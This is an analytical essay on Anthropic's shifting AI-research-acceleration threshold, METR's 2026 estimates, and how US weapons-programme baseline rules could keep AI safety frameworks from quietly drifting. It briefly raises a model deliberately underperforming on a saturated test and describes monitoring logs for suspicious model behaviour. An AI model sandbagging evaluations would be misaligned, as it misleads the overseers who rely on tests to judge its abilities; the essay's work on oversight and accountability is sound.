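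Anthropic's published estimates rose over the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published on 9 November, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card (the company's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks earlier. He also recalls a speed-up of about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model.

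Anthropic was by then preparing to go public, and it made its next statements in securities filings, where a misleading claim can bring legal liability. In an amended prospectus on 2 November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not determined that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating the data, according to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

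Three days later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

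Two more documents followed within a week. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company announced in a second amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

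The policy contributes to this confusion. Since April, "dramatic acceleration" has referred to the pace of progress, whether or not any single model caused it. Yet Anthropic still uses the threshold to classify individual models, and some of its obligations depend on that classification.

### METR's estimate

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple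 were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

- In METR's main analysis, scores since October 2025 rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.
- Other reasonable choices about the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of them fitted the data about equally well, as Brinsa notes.
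- When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The threshold requires an acceleration that seems likely to continue, so the shape of the trend matters as well as its slope. Mowshowitz writes that with only public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise kept its old pace. That is hard to argue once unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. That slope would be an acceleration, but less than a doubling.

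METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

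### The old wordings applied to the new evidence

A rough calculation shows how much the definitions differ. If Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 is set at 10 points a year, METR's central estimate for October 2026 is 20 points a year. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 10 points, it adds 8, and the pace without AI would be 12.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's index suggests that progress before April 2024 ran at about half the later pace. If so, it was about 5 points a year, and the threshold was 10 or 11. The October pace of 20 is far above that. Even on the stricter reading, which counts only what AI adds, the earlier 5 points plus AI's 8 make 13, which is still above the threshold. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI tracked the best score from any company and METR tracked Anthropic's models.

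The result is closer under version 3.1. A pace of 20 points is about 1.7 times the 12 that Anthropic would reach without AI, so METR's central figures fall short of an observed doubling. At the upper end of METR's range, a pace of 30 points with the same 80 per cent share would mean a pace of 14 without AI, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold. It would also have crossed the threshold if progress without AI had slowed since 2025, as in the case that prompted the July rewrite.

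Version 3.4 keeps that test and adds a baseline, the fastest extended pace from before AI helped much, but does not specify which period that was. METR's reference period may include a relatively slow stretch, in which case the fastest pace was above 10 points and the company would need more than 20. On METR's central figures, observed progress alone therefore does not clearly meet the July wording. The wording is much easier to meet with expected progress, which Anthropic used for its November determination.

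The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic already had some reason to expect a doubling in August, when its central estimate was just below two and its models were still improving. Its public statement that research was not yet twice as fast concerned only what it had observed. Anthropic could answer that it thought its estimate was probably too high and that it was not yet confident the acceleration would continue. The policy doesn't define what counts as an expectation, so neither Anthropic nor a critic can show that the other is wrong.

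### Honest difficulty or a moving line

Much of the record suggests that Anthropic was struggling to define something hard to measure. Despite unusual access, METR could only narrow the speed-up to a range of about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. The February definition had a weak reference period, and the problem Anthropic fixed in July was real. The company also recorded both rewrites in its changelog. Four months after the second, it declared the threshold met based on a forecast rather than waiting for firmer measurements.

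The timing supports the less charitable reading. Anthropic narrowed the threshold on 8 July, a week before METR thinks its models may have crossed it. A judgement was also pending in the next Risk Report, due by August. Version 3.4 let the company set the cutoff for each report up to 30 days before publication, so the August report could leave out newer developments. In the changelog, Anthropic explained why it had changed the definition but did not say whether its current models would have crossed the old threshold.

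That omission matters less than it might, because the July rewrite probably did not decide the August result. Anthropic's published reason was that AI had not doubled the speed of its research compared with research without AI. If so, it would not have observed a doubling under the April wording either. The extra condition gave Anthropic more leeway if its estimate was too low. The April rewrite may have changed the threshold more than the July one did, since it replaced a slow historical period with a faster reference rate, and Anthropic described that revision as mostly clarification.

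On this evidence, the changes to the definition look more like repairs than concealment, though Anthropic should have published the result under each old wording. The August report is harder to defend. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the company's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it that the estimate was just below the threshold or that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed it.

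### What followed

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy requires it to delay development or deployment in two situations involving a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must first make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their overall risk reduction. Neither rule applies when rivals are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

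The threshold does call for internal measures. Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the best-equipped attackers. It also plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats and suspicious behaviour. It intends to check its models' behaviour systematically and have an internal team that finds more ways round its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programmes do. Its non-binding recommendations for the industry also include security against theft by states and controls that even a company's chief executive could not easily evade.

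Anthropic has one firm obligation to get outside review. If a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold, external reviewers must assess every section of the private version, though Anthropic may divide the sections among them. But this duty depends on a finding about a particular model, and Anthropic's November determination rested on expectations about future models, so the company could have met the threshold without having a model that triggers the review. A separate duty to publish an analysis within 30 days has a similar limit, because it begins when Anthropic finds that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly.

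The threshold may soon change again. 杨 reports that Anthropic said in the 2 November filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering updating its policy to preserve human control.

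## Keeping the original baseline on record

Anthropic keeps its old policies online, so outsiders can apply all three of its definitions of automated research to the same evidence. But somebody still has to measure current models against the old promises, and this gets harder as companies retire tests and models. The first step in resisting quiet rebaselining is therefore to preserve the original baseline (the first approved version of the target) and to keep reporting results against it after newer versions replace it. The US Department of Defense began doing this for its weapons programmes in 2006, after auditors showed how much its reports left out.

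### What the resets hid

The US Department of Defense sends Congress regular Selected Acquisition Reports on its major weapons programmes. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) analysed more than 650 of them, covering 1996 to 2003. The department compared each programme's latest unit cost with its most recent approved baseline, so every new baseline reset measured cost growth to zero and shortened the period under review. Of the 81 programmes in the 2003 reports, 49 had changed baseline more than once. The F-22A fighter, then called the F/A-22, had changed baseline 14 times since 1992.

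The table gives some of GAO's comparisons, with inflation removed.

| Programme | Reported change in unit cost since the latest baseline | Change since the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | Down 0.3% in 4 months | Up 72% in 143 months |
| H-1 helicopter upgrades | Down 1% in 20 months | Up 102% in 87 months |
| V-22 aircraft | Up 6% in 20 months | Up 132% in 212 months |
| Medium tactical trucks | Down 5% in 7 months | Up 155% in 177 months |
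| Javelin anti-tank missile | Up 4% in 34 months | Up 208% in 174 months |

The law required only the comparison in the middle column. The department also reported cumulative changes elsewhere in the same documents, but it didn't adjust them for inflation, which can hide real growth.

Resetting baselines also hid recent cost increases. The Stryker armoured vehicle's reported unit cost had grown by 1.3 per cent in the two months since its latest baseline, but by 21 per cent over the year. GAO therefore recommended comparing each new estimate with three others: the first full estimate, the current baseline (or the previous one if the programme had just changed it) and the estimate in the previous year's budget request.

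Congress could also learn of a new baseline too late to use it. The DD(X) destroyer programme adopted one in April 2002, but the baseline did not appear in a report to Congress until April 2003, after Congress had passed the next defence budget.

The department accepted the recommendations. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), the department began listing unit costs under every baseline set for a programme and sending Congress a summary of new baselines, with the date and reason for each.

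### The original baseline estimate

Congress went further in a defence act of January 2006, which created an "original Baseline Estimate" and required the department to measure cost growth against it as well as against the current baseline. Cost growth of 30 or 50 per cent over the original estimate triggers a breach, alongside the existing triggers at 15 and 25 per cent over the current baseline.

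Under the U.S. Code, as it stood before the defence act of December 2025, the original baseline is the one officials prepare before a programme enters full development, or at the programme's start if that is later. Congress added this timing in October 2006. A Senate committee report, reproduced on the contracting website Wifcon, had proposed clarifying the definition months after Congress first wrote it.

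The department may replace the original baseline only when unit cost has grown past the higher trigger on either baseline, and it must give Congress its reasons in the next report. A programme therefore cannot avoid a critical breach by moving its original baseline first. But after a severe overrun, growth can then be measured from a new baseline. If unit cost had grown by 50 per cent when the department replaced the original, it could grow by another 49 per cent without reaching the 50 per cent trigger again, although it would then be more than twice the first estimate. Because the trigger can move, the reports should always include the first estimate.

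If a programme's unit cost was already more than 50 per cent above its original baseline on 6 January 2006, Congress made its current baseline the new original for calculating breaches. Later reports still had to show the first estimate, the one that replaced it and any further revision.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* explains that the F-22A and the Global Hawk surveillance drone both exceeded their original baselines by more than 50 per cent in the reports of April 2006, but neither overrun counted as a breach. Global Hawk breached anyway because it was also more than 25 per cent over its current baseline.

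Without this rule, every such programme would have breached at once because of cost growth that might be years old. The drawback was that only the programmes with the worst overruns got a fresh start. The Joint Strike Fighter, which was between 30 and 50 per cent over its original baseline, did not get one.

GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) reports 7 breaches in 2004 and 17 in 2005, the first year the department applied the new rule. Thirteen of the 17 were measured against original baselines, and at least 11 of those would not have been breaches under the old rule. GAO concluded that the department could no longer avoid a breach simply by revising a baseline.

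Preserving a baseline does not help if the new figure is incomplete. In April 2005, the Air Force told Congress that Global Hawk's procurement unit cost had risen 18 per cent above its current baseline. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2005) put the increase at 31 per cent, enough to require certification by the Secretary of Defense. The Air Force had left out $400.6 million of known costs for items such as sensors, ground stations and parts. An AI company could make the same mistake by comparing an old threshold with results that omit its strongest in-house model.

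### How small increases add up

Suppose a weapon has a baseline cost of $100 million per unit, and the only breach trigger is growth of 15 per cent over the current baseline. The cost rises by 14 per cent, to $114 million, and the department adopts that as the new baseline. If the same thing happens three more times, the cost reaches about $169 million. That is 69 per cent above the original baseline, but the trigger never goes off because each report shows growth of only 14 per cent.

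Triggers measured against the original baseline would detect this. The second increase brings the total to 29.96 per cent above that baseline, just short of the 30 per cent trigger. The third passes that trigger, and the fourth passes the 50 per cent trigger.

A threshold for the speed of AI research can fail in the same way. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some index, and the company promises to act if that pace doubles, but it compares each year's gain only with the previous year's. If the pace rises 1.6-fold every year, the models gain 16 points in the next year, then about 26, 41 and 66. The company never reports a doubling, although the pace has more than doubled from the first year's level after two years and risen more than sixfold after four.

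One of the two reference rates in Anthropic's current threshold is the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI. Neither rate is tied to the previous year, but this one has no fixed dates. If Anthropic later decided that AI's help had been insignificant for longer than it first thought, a faster period could become the reference. If the reference rose from 10 points to 16, a doubling would require 32 points instead of 20. Naming the reference period's months in the policy would prevent this.

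The other reference rate is Anthropic's expected pace without AI. Anthropic has to make a new estimate of this rate each time, so it should keep a record of its earlier estimates and the method behind them.

A fixed reference period can still be a poor one, like the 2018 to 2024 period in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. A company in this position can add a better period and keep reporting against the old one for comparison.

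The wording of a commitment can also drift over several revisions, each of which may look like a small clarification, until it requires much less than the original did. A redline of the latest revision shows only the most recent changes, so the company should also publish one that compares the current text with the original.

### Freezing the first version of a safety framework

An AI company needs to preserve the text of its commitment, the tests, the scoring rules and whatever the commitment uses as a reference.

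The company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the policy's text. Software calculates this short string of characters from the file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however long the file is. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to write a second document with the same fingerprint. Anyone with a copy of the policy can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one.

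The fingerprint does not prove when the company wrote the document, so the company has to record the fingerprint somewhere it cannot edit later, such as a timestamping service, a regulatory filing or several independent archives. It should also state publicly which document the fingerprint belongs to. Otherwise it could record fingerprints for several texts and later reveal the most convenient one.

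Fingerprints also work for tests that a company must keep secret. Questions about pathogens may be dangerous to publish, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. The company can publish the fingerprint of the question set and give a sealed copy of the questions to an outside evaluator, who can later confirm that the questions have not changed. If the file is very short, such as a single pass mark, the company should add random characters before calculating the fingerprint, because outsiders could otherwise guess the contents and check their guesses against the fingerprint.

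The scoring rules include the pass mark, the grading instructions, the number of attempts and the tools a model may use. If another AI model grades the answers, the company needs to keep that model too, since a newer grader might mark the same answers differently.

Testers should run the original test twice, once with the original methods for drawing out a model's abilities and once with the best current methods. The first run shows how much the model has changed, and the second shows what it can do. The second run should decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, because people who want to misuse the model will have the latest prompts and tools.

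Some baselines are also hard to preserve. Testing a model directly against the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's biological threshold, for example, requires a working copy of a 2023 model. Even then, volunteers in the comparison group may have learned a lot from newer models before the trial began.

The company also has to decide which version counts as the original. The F-22A's unit cost had grown by 72 per cent since its first full baseline in 1992, but GAO has also reported growth of more than 100 per cent since the programme began in 1986. The figures differ partly because they use slightly different measures of cost and partly because they start from different dates. A sensible rule for a safety framework is to set the baseline for each threshold separately, using the first version specific enough to apply to a model.

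A company would start a new record for each threshold it adds later and keep the record for each one it removes. OpenAI would still report how its models perform against its old persuasion threshold, and Anthropic would do the same for its entry-level researcher threshold. Companies that have already revised their frameworks several times could borrow the 2006 transition rule, measuring future breaches against the current version while continuing to show the first one.

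U.S. defence law also offers a format for reporting the results. A December 2024 provision in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* requires cost-growth reports on highly secret programmes to give each milestone's date in the original baseline, the current baseline and the current estimate. The Code requires breach reports on other major programmes to state the baseline's type and date, along with both the current and the total change.

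The invented company raised its threshold from half of the laboratory tasks to four-fifths. If a model then completed 60 per cent of them, the company would report that the model crossed the original threshold, which would have required outside testing, but did not cross the current one. The company would still follow the current version, but readers could see immediately what the revision changed.

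### Comparing abilities without a common unit

The main objection to this approach is that capability, unlike money, has no common unit. Auditors can express a rise from $100 million to $169 million as a percentage, but they can't do the same for scores on two different biology tests or two descriptions of a catastrophe. AI companies will therefore seldom be able to report cumulative drift as a single number.

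Cost comparisons also depend on what is held constant. In constant 2005 dollars, the F/A-18E/F fighter's unit cost rose 37 per cent between the first estimate and the later one, from $70.2 million to $96.0 million. Before adjusting for inflation, the cost seemed almost unchanged, at $94.6 million and then $94.9 million, because the two estimates included very different amounts of inflation.

Changes in quantity cause similar problems. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* describes a small bomb whose purchase price fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the department had cut its order from 24,000 bombs to 12,600, which spread the programme's fixed costs over fewer bombs. The official unit cost rose by 17 per cent and caused a breach.

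The department used to adjust for such changes before deciding whether a programme had breached. The Comanche helicopter's unit cost grew by 62 per cent as the planned order fell from 1,213 to 650. The department attributed 44 percentage points to the smaller order and reported the other 18, which kept the programme below the 25 per cent trigger for certification. In 2001, Global Hawk's unit cost grew by 70 per cent, but the department reported no growth. GAO calculated that without these adjustments, 19 programmes rather than 10 would have exceeded the certification trigger between 2001 and 2003.

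Some of the adjustments may have been fair, but Congress generally could not see them. GAO recommended that the department disclose them in full. Likewise, an AI company may argue that an old test exaggerates the danger, but it should publish the unadjusted result next to the argument.

AI companies can also compare a model's verdicts under the original and current versions of a framework, even if the two versions use different units. Applying each version should show whether the model crosses the threshold (yes, no or "cannot tell") and what the company must do if it does. If the model crosses the threshold under the original version but not under the current one, the revision has removed an obligation.

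#### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. It then cannot measure further progress, but it can still show that a model has passed the original mark. If the company believes the test was always too easy to indicate danger, the record should include the date models first passed the mark and the evidence that led the company to disregard it.

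A saturated test is still worth running occasionally, because an unexpected fall in the score could mean that the testers put in less effort or that the model deliberately underperformed.

When a company introduces a harder test, it can give both tests to the same models. Suppose four models get these scores:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% |
| B | 70% | 20% |
| C | 95% | 45% |
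| D | 99% | 80% |

The old test hardly separates model C from model D, so the company has a good reason to replace it. But if the old threshold was 50 per cent, it fell between models A and B, which scored 5 and 20 per cent on the new test. A new threshold of 60 per cent would be much more permissive, because B and C would no longer cross it. Outsiders can see this even though points on the two tests are not equivalent.

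The comparison works best when both tests rank the models in roughly the same order. If the new test reversed the order of models A and B, the two tests would probably be measuring different abilities, and the company should not convert one pass mark into the other. Even a careful index that combines many tests leaves considerable uncertainty, as METR found when it estimated Anthropic's acceleration.

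#### When the threat model changes

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and how an AI model would help them. When a company changes its threat model, it may have no pair of scores to compare. It can instead write down a fixed set of hypothetical cases and judge each one under both the old and new thresholds.

Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is a good candidate for keeping the original baseline on record, because between versions 3.0 and 3.4 it changed to include less destructive weapons but require more expertise from the model.

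| Imaginary model | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps a team build a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but cannot replace a leading specialist | Crosses | Does not cross |
| Can replace a leading specialist, but only for a weapon comparable to COVID-19 | Does not cross | Crosses |
| Can replace a leading specialist for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Crosses | Crosses |

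The first two cases show where the versions differ. If a real model resembles the first case, the revision has removed an obligation. A company should write its cases before it needs them and add new ones without deleting the old. Otherwise, it could choose only cases that make a revision look harmless.

Reporting against old threat models will produce some unhelpful alarms. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wanting More for JPATS*, Sue Payton, then the Air Force's top acquisition official, makes a similar complaint about the original baseline rule. She attributes a training aircraft's breach to improvements the services wanted, and predicts that adding capability in stages will cause more breaches. Readers of a safety report may stop paying attention if every edition announces that models have crossed the same obsolete thresholds. The company can announce each crossing prominently once,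 with an explanation, and then list it in a permanent table.

Some old commitments rely on written arguments, like Anthropic's affirmative cases, and have no test to repeat. A company can preserve those arguments and ask outside reviewers to apply the commitment's original wording to a new model. If the reviewers cannot reach an answer, the company should report "cannot tell" and explain what evidence is missing.

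## Setting the levels that trigger a report

A preserved baseline lets outsiders see how far a company has drifted, but only a breach trigger obliges anyone to act. The trigger should fire while there is still time to respond and leave little room for argument. Congress has repeatedly amended the Nunn-McCurdy triggers since 1982, and the results show where such schemes tend to fail.

### The Nunn-McCurdy levels

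The act has two grades of breach, and each applies to growth over either baseline.

| Grade | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

The percentages apply to two measures of cost. Program acquisition unit cost is the total cost of development, procurement and construction divided by the number of units. Procurement unit cost is the cost of procurement alone divided by the number of units bought. Once a programme has money for procurement, it is in breach if either measure grows by the relevant percentage over either baseline.

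The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* also settles two points that are likely to be disputed. An increase of exactly 15 per cent counts as a breach, and officials must calculate every increase in constant dollars, so general inflation alone should not cause a breach.

| Who acts | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Report unit costs to the service acquisition executive, the senior buying official in each military department | 30 days after each quarter ends |
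| Programme manager | Send an extra report on finding "reasonable cause to believe" that a significant breach has occurred | Immediately |
| Service acquisition executive | Determine whether costs have crossed either level | In time for the notice to Congress |
| Secretary of the military department | Confirm the breach and notify Congress in writing | 45 days after the quarter ends, or after the date of the extra report |

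The U.S. Code requires a manager to report a suspected breach before anyone has confirmed it. It also bars the department from committing funds to the programme's major contracts if the Secretary determines that a breach has occurred but Congress does not receive the required report (or, for a critical breach, the certification). But the Secretary can avoid this spending freeze by not making a determination.

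The process can also be slow. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2016 that the certification could come up to 255 days after a manager first reasonably believed a critical breach had occurred. When the Senate debated the original proposal in 1981, Senator John Tower compared reporting overruns after the fact to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

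### What changed in 2025 and 2026

These percentages and deadlines were in the Code in August 2025. Congress passed a defence act with extensive acquisition reforms that December, so anyone quoting the figures as current law should check the amended text. The clearest changes are to which programmes and costs the triggers cover.

In June 2025, a programme came under the Nunn-McCurdy Act if the Defense Department expected to spend more than about $525 million on its development or $3.065 billion on procurement, in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. The levels are now $1 billion and $4.5 billion in 2024 dollars. US prices rose by roughly a fifth between those years, so inflation accounts for less than half of each increase. A programme below the new levels cannot have a Nunn-McCurdy breach, however large its percentage overrun, unless the Secretary of Defense designates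 it as major.

The December act also ended a similar reporting requirement for the cost of operating and supporting weapons, which makes up about 70 per cent of their lifetime cost. Until then, military departments had to report growth of at least 25 per cent over the latest independent estimate or 50 per cent over the original one. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026) found that 14 of the 36 systems reviewed for fiscal years 2023 and 2024 had reached one of those levels.

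The Nunn-McCurdy triggers do not cover programmes that use a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. GAO reported in July 2026 that the department plans to invest at least $49 billion in 23 such programmes.

*Senate lawmakers bring back acquisition reforms dropped from final 2026 NDAA* (Obis) describes new triggers proposed in a Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027. Contractors would have to notify the department if a price rose more than 25 per cent above the agreed bid or the previous year's price, or was 50 per cent higher than the government had paid in the past five years. The five-year comparison would catch a series of increases that each stayed under 25 per cent.

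### When breaches occurred, and why

In a 2011 study, GAO counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, in 47 of the 134 major programmes the department had in that period. Thirty-nine of the breaches were critical, and 18 programmes breached more than once.

Of the 74 breaches, 46 came in 2001, 2005, 2006 and 2009. The number peaked in 2005 and 2006, after the new comparison with original baselines began. In 2001 and 2009, new presidential administrations took office, and the department had skipped its usual annual reports to Congress during both handovers, which may have delayed reports of some breaches. In 2001, officials also began funding several programmes according to higher, independent cost estimates. The number of breaches in a year therefore depends partly on when officials checked and whose estimate they used. An AI company that hired better testers might likewise discover all at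 once that several models had crossed its thresholds.

Programmes usually gave several reasons for a breach, citing engineering and design problems in 50 cases, schedule problems in 44, changes in quantity in 41 and revised estimates in 38. Since 2009, the department has also had to investigate the root causes of critical breaches, and some of its findings were more critical than the programmes' own explanations. The department had blamed the DDG-1000 destroyer's breach on a cut from ten ships to three, but its investigators also pointed to ten new technologies, four of them immature when the programme began. The Apache Block III helicopter programme blamed the addition of 56 newly built aircraft, but independent estimates showed that it would have had a critical breach even without them.

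Breaches later became rarer, with the Congressional Research Service reporting 24 in the ten years from 2012, or 2.4 a year, compared with about 5.7 a year in GAO's period. Better cost control may be one reason, but the Service's earlier report also suggested tight budgets, fewer new programmes and the cancellation of troubled ones, so a low number of breaches is not enough to show that a reporting scheme is working.

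### How a ratio can mislead

As the small bomb's breach showed, unit cost can rise simply because an order shrinks. A larger order can also hide an overrun. In this invented programme, each weapon always costs $10 million to build.

| | Development cost | Units | Total cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $2 billion | 200 | $20 million |
| Smaller order, no overrun | $2 billion | 100 | $30 million |
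| Development overrun | $4 billion | 200 | $30 million |
| Development overrun, larger order | $4 billion | 400 | $20 million |

The second and third rows both show growth of 50 per cent, which is a critical breach, although only one has an overrun. In the last row, the development cost has doubled, but the larger order completely hides the increase.

The Excalibur artillery shell had a breach of the second kind. The Army cut its order from 30,000 shells to 6,264 after reassessing its needs, and unit cost rose by nearly 200 per cent while total cost fell by 36 per cent. But a smaller order doesn't always rule out a cost problem, because the department often cuts quantities in response to overruns.

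GAO suggested also tracking research and development costs, which do not depend on the size of the order. When it applied the 30 and 50 per cent levels to those costs alone, it found 13 programmes that would have breached them but had never had a Nunn-McCurdy breach. Nine of these breaches would have been critical.

Congress dealt with harmless quantity changes by reducing the consequences of a breach. According to the Congressional Research Service, since 2012 a programme with a critical breach can keep its earlier approval to proceed if it meets two conditions. First, if the quantity had not changed, unit cost would have grown by no more than 5 per cent over the current baseline or 10 per cent over the original. Second, the change in quantity must not be a response to rising costs, delays or trouble meeting requirements. Congress still receives notice of the breach, so it can examine the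 explanation.

AI companies use ratios too. If a model's filters let through 10 dangerous answers in a million conversations one month and 15 in three million the next, the rate has halved but the number of dangerous answers has risen by half. A threshold like Amazon's, which compares a model with current public tools, has a similar weakness. A company should publish both parts of any ratio it uses and set a separate trigger for the part that measures harm most directly.

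### A warning level before the breach level

Nearly 40 per cent of the breaches in GAO's study came after the decision to start production, when a programme has fewer options for restructuring. Most cost growth happens during development, but the total may not reach a trigger until later. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, therefore began reviewing some programmes when their costs exceeded the current baseline by 10 per cent or the original by 25 per cent. In 2011, officials said it was too early to tell whether these reviews prevented critical breaches.

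An AI company can set a similar warning level by working backwards from its breach level. The invented company's original threshold was half the laboratory tasks, and scores have been rising by about 20 percentage points every nine months. The company tests every three months and needs six months to build the required safeguards. A model could reach the warning level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, so the company needs nine months' notice. Its warning level should therefore be 30 per cent.

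This calculation assumes a steady pace. If scores began to rise twice as fast, the same gap would give only four and a half months' notice, and three of those could pass before the next test. The company should recalculate the warning level after every round of tests and leave some margin. Reaching the warning level should require only a report and further tests, so that staff have little reason to avoid it.

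### Three rules for uncertain results

A capability test gives a range of plausible results, whereas accountants can calculate a programme's current cost estimate to the dollar. The company therefore has to decide in advance how to treat a range that includes the threshold. It could act when its central estimate reaches the threshold, when the upper bound does, or when it can no longer rule out that the model has crossed it.

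Anthropic applied the "cannot rule out" rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed this threshold. Anthropic explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. It did rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day.

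The precaution imposed a relatively small burden. Anthropic expected the new filters to affect only a narrow range of topics, and it reserved the option to remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The narrower insider standard may also have made ASL-3 easier to meet. Still, waiting for proof could have taken a long time, since even Anthropic's laboratory trial was inconclusive.

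The choice of rule can affect when a threshold counts as crossed, as well as whether it does. For OpenAI's Astra, a duty to report when there was doubt about a crossing would have started 25 days before a duty that required a finding.

"Cannot rule out" is too vague, because nobody can exclude every possibility. The invented company can make it precise by allowing for known weaknesses in its test. It gives the tasks to 25 volunteers, whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of their average is 25 ÷ √25, or 5 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 10 points either side. The company knows from experience that better prompts and tools discovered after a test can add up to 10 points. It therefore adds 10 points to the upper end of the interval and treats the threshold as ruled out only if the total is below 50 per cent.

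Four rounds of testing, each on the company's newest model, give these results:

| Test | Average score | 95% interval | Upper bound plus allowance | Rules that say the model has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32% | 22–42% | 52% | Cannot rule out |
| April | 41% | 31–51% | 61% | Cannot rule out, upper bound |
| July | 47% | 37–57% | 67% | Cannot rule out, upper bound |
| October | 52% | 42–62% | 72% | All three |

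The same data therefore give a first crossing in January, April or October, depending on the rule. A company that had not chosen its rule beforehand could defend any of these dates, and would be tempted to choose the one that suited its release schedule.

The rules also create different incentives for testing. With 100 volunteers instead of 25, the April interval would shrink to 36–46 per cent and the upper-bound rule would not trigger a report. That rule therefore gives a company that wants to avoid false alarms a reason to run larger trials. A rule that required action only when the whole interval was above 50 per cent would encourage smaller trials, because their imprecise results would rarely show that a model had crossed the threshold.

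### False alarms and late alarms

The next table shows how often each rule would give the wrong result for two models with 25 volunteers. One model's true average on the test is 55 per cent, which is over the threshold, and the other's is 35 per cent.

| Rule | Lowest measured average that fires it | Chance of missing the 55% model | Chance of a false alarm for the 35% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 50% | 16% | 0.1% |
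| Upper bound | 40% | 0.1% | 16% |
| Cannot rule out | 30% | Almost zero | 84% |

The 84 per cent is excessive only if the test captures everything the second model can do. If better tools would raise that model's score by 20 points, it is really over the threshold, and the "cannot rule out" rule would catch it 84 per cent of the time, the upper-bound rule 16 per cent of the time and the central-estimate rule almost never.

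If a false alarm does harm F and a late alarm does harm L, the company should act when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds F ÷ (F + L). If the two harms are equal, that chance is one half, which is roughly where the central-estimate rule triggers action. Acting when the upper bound of a 95 per cent interval reaches the threshold means acting at a chance of about 2.5 per cent, which makes sense if a late alarm does 39 times as much harm as a false one. A ratio that high is easy to defend for a threshold meant to prevent mass deaths.

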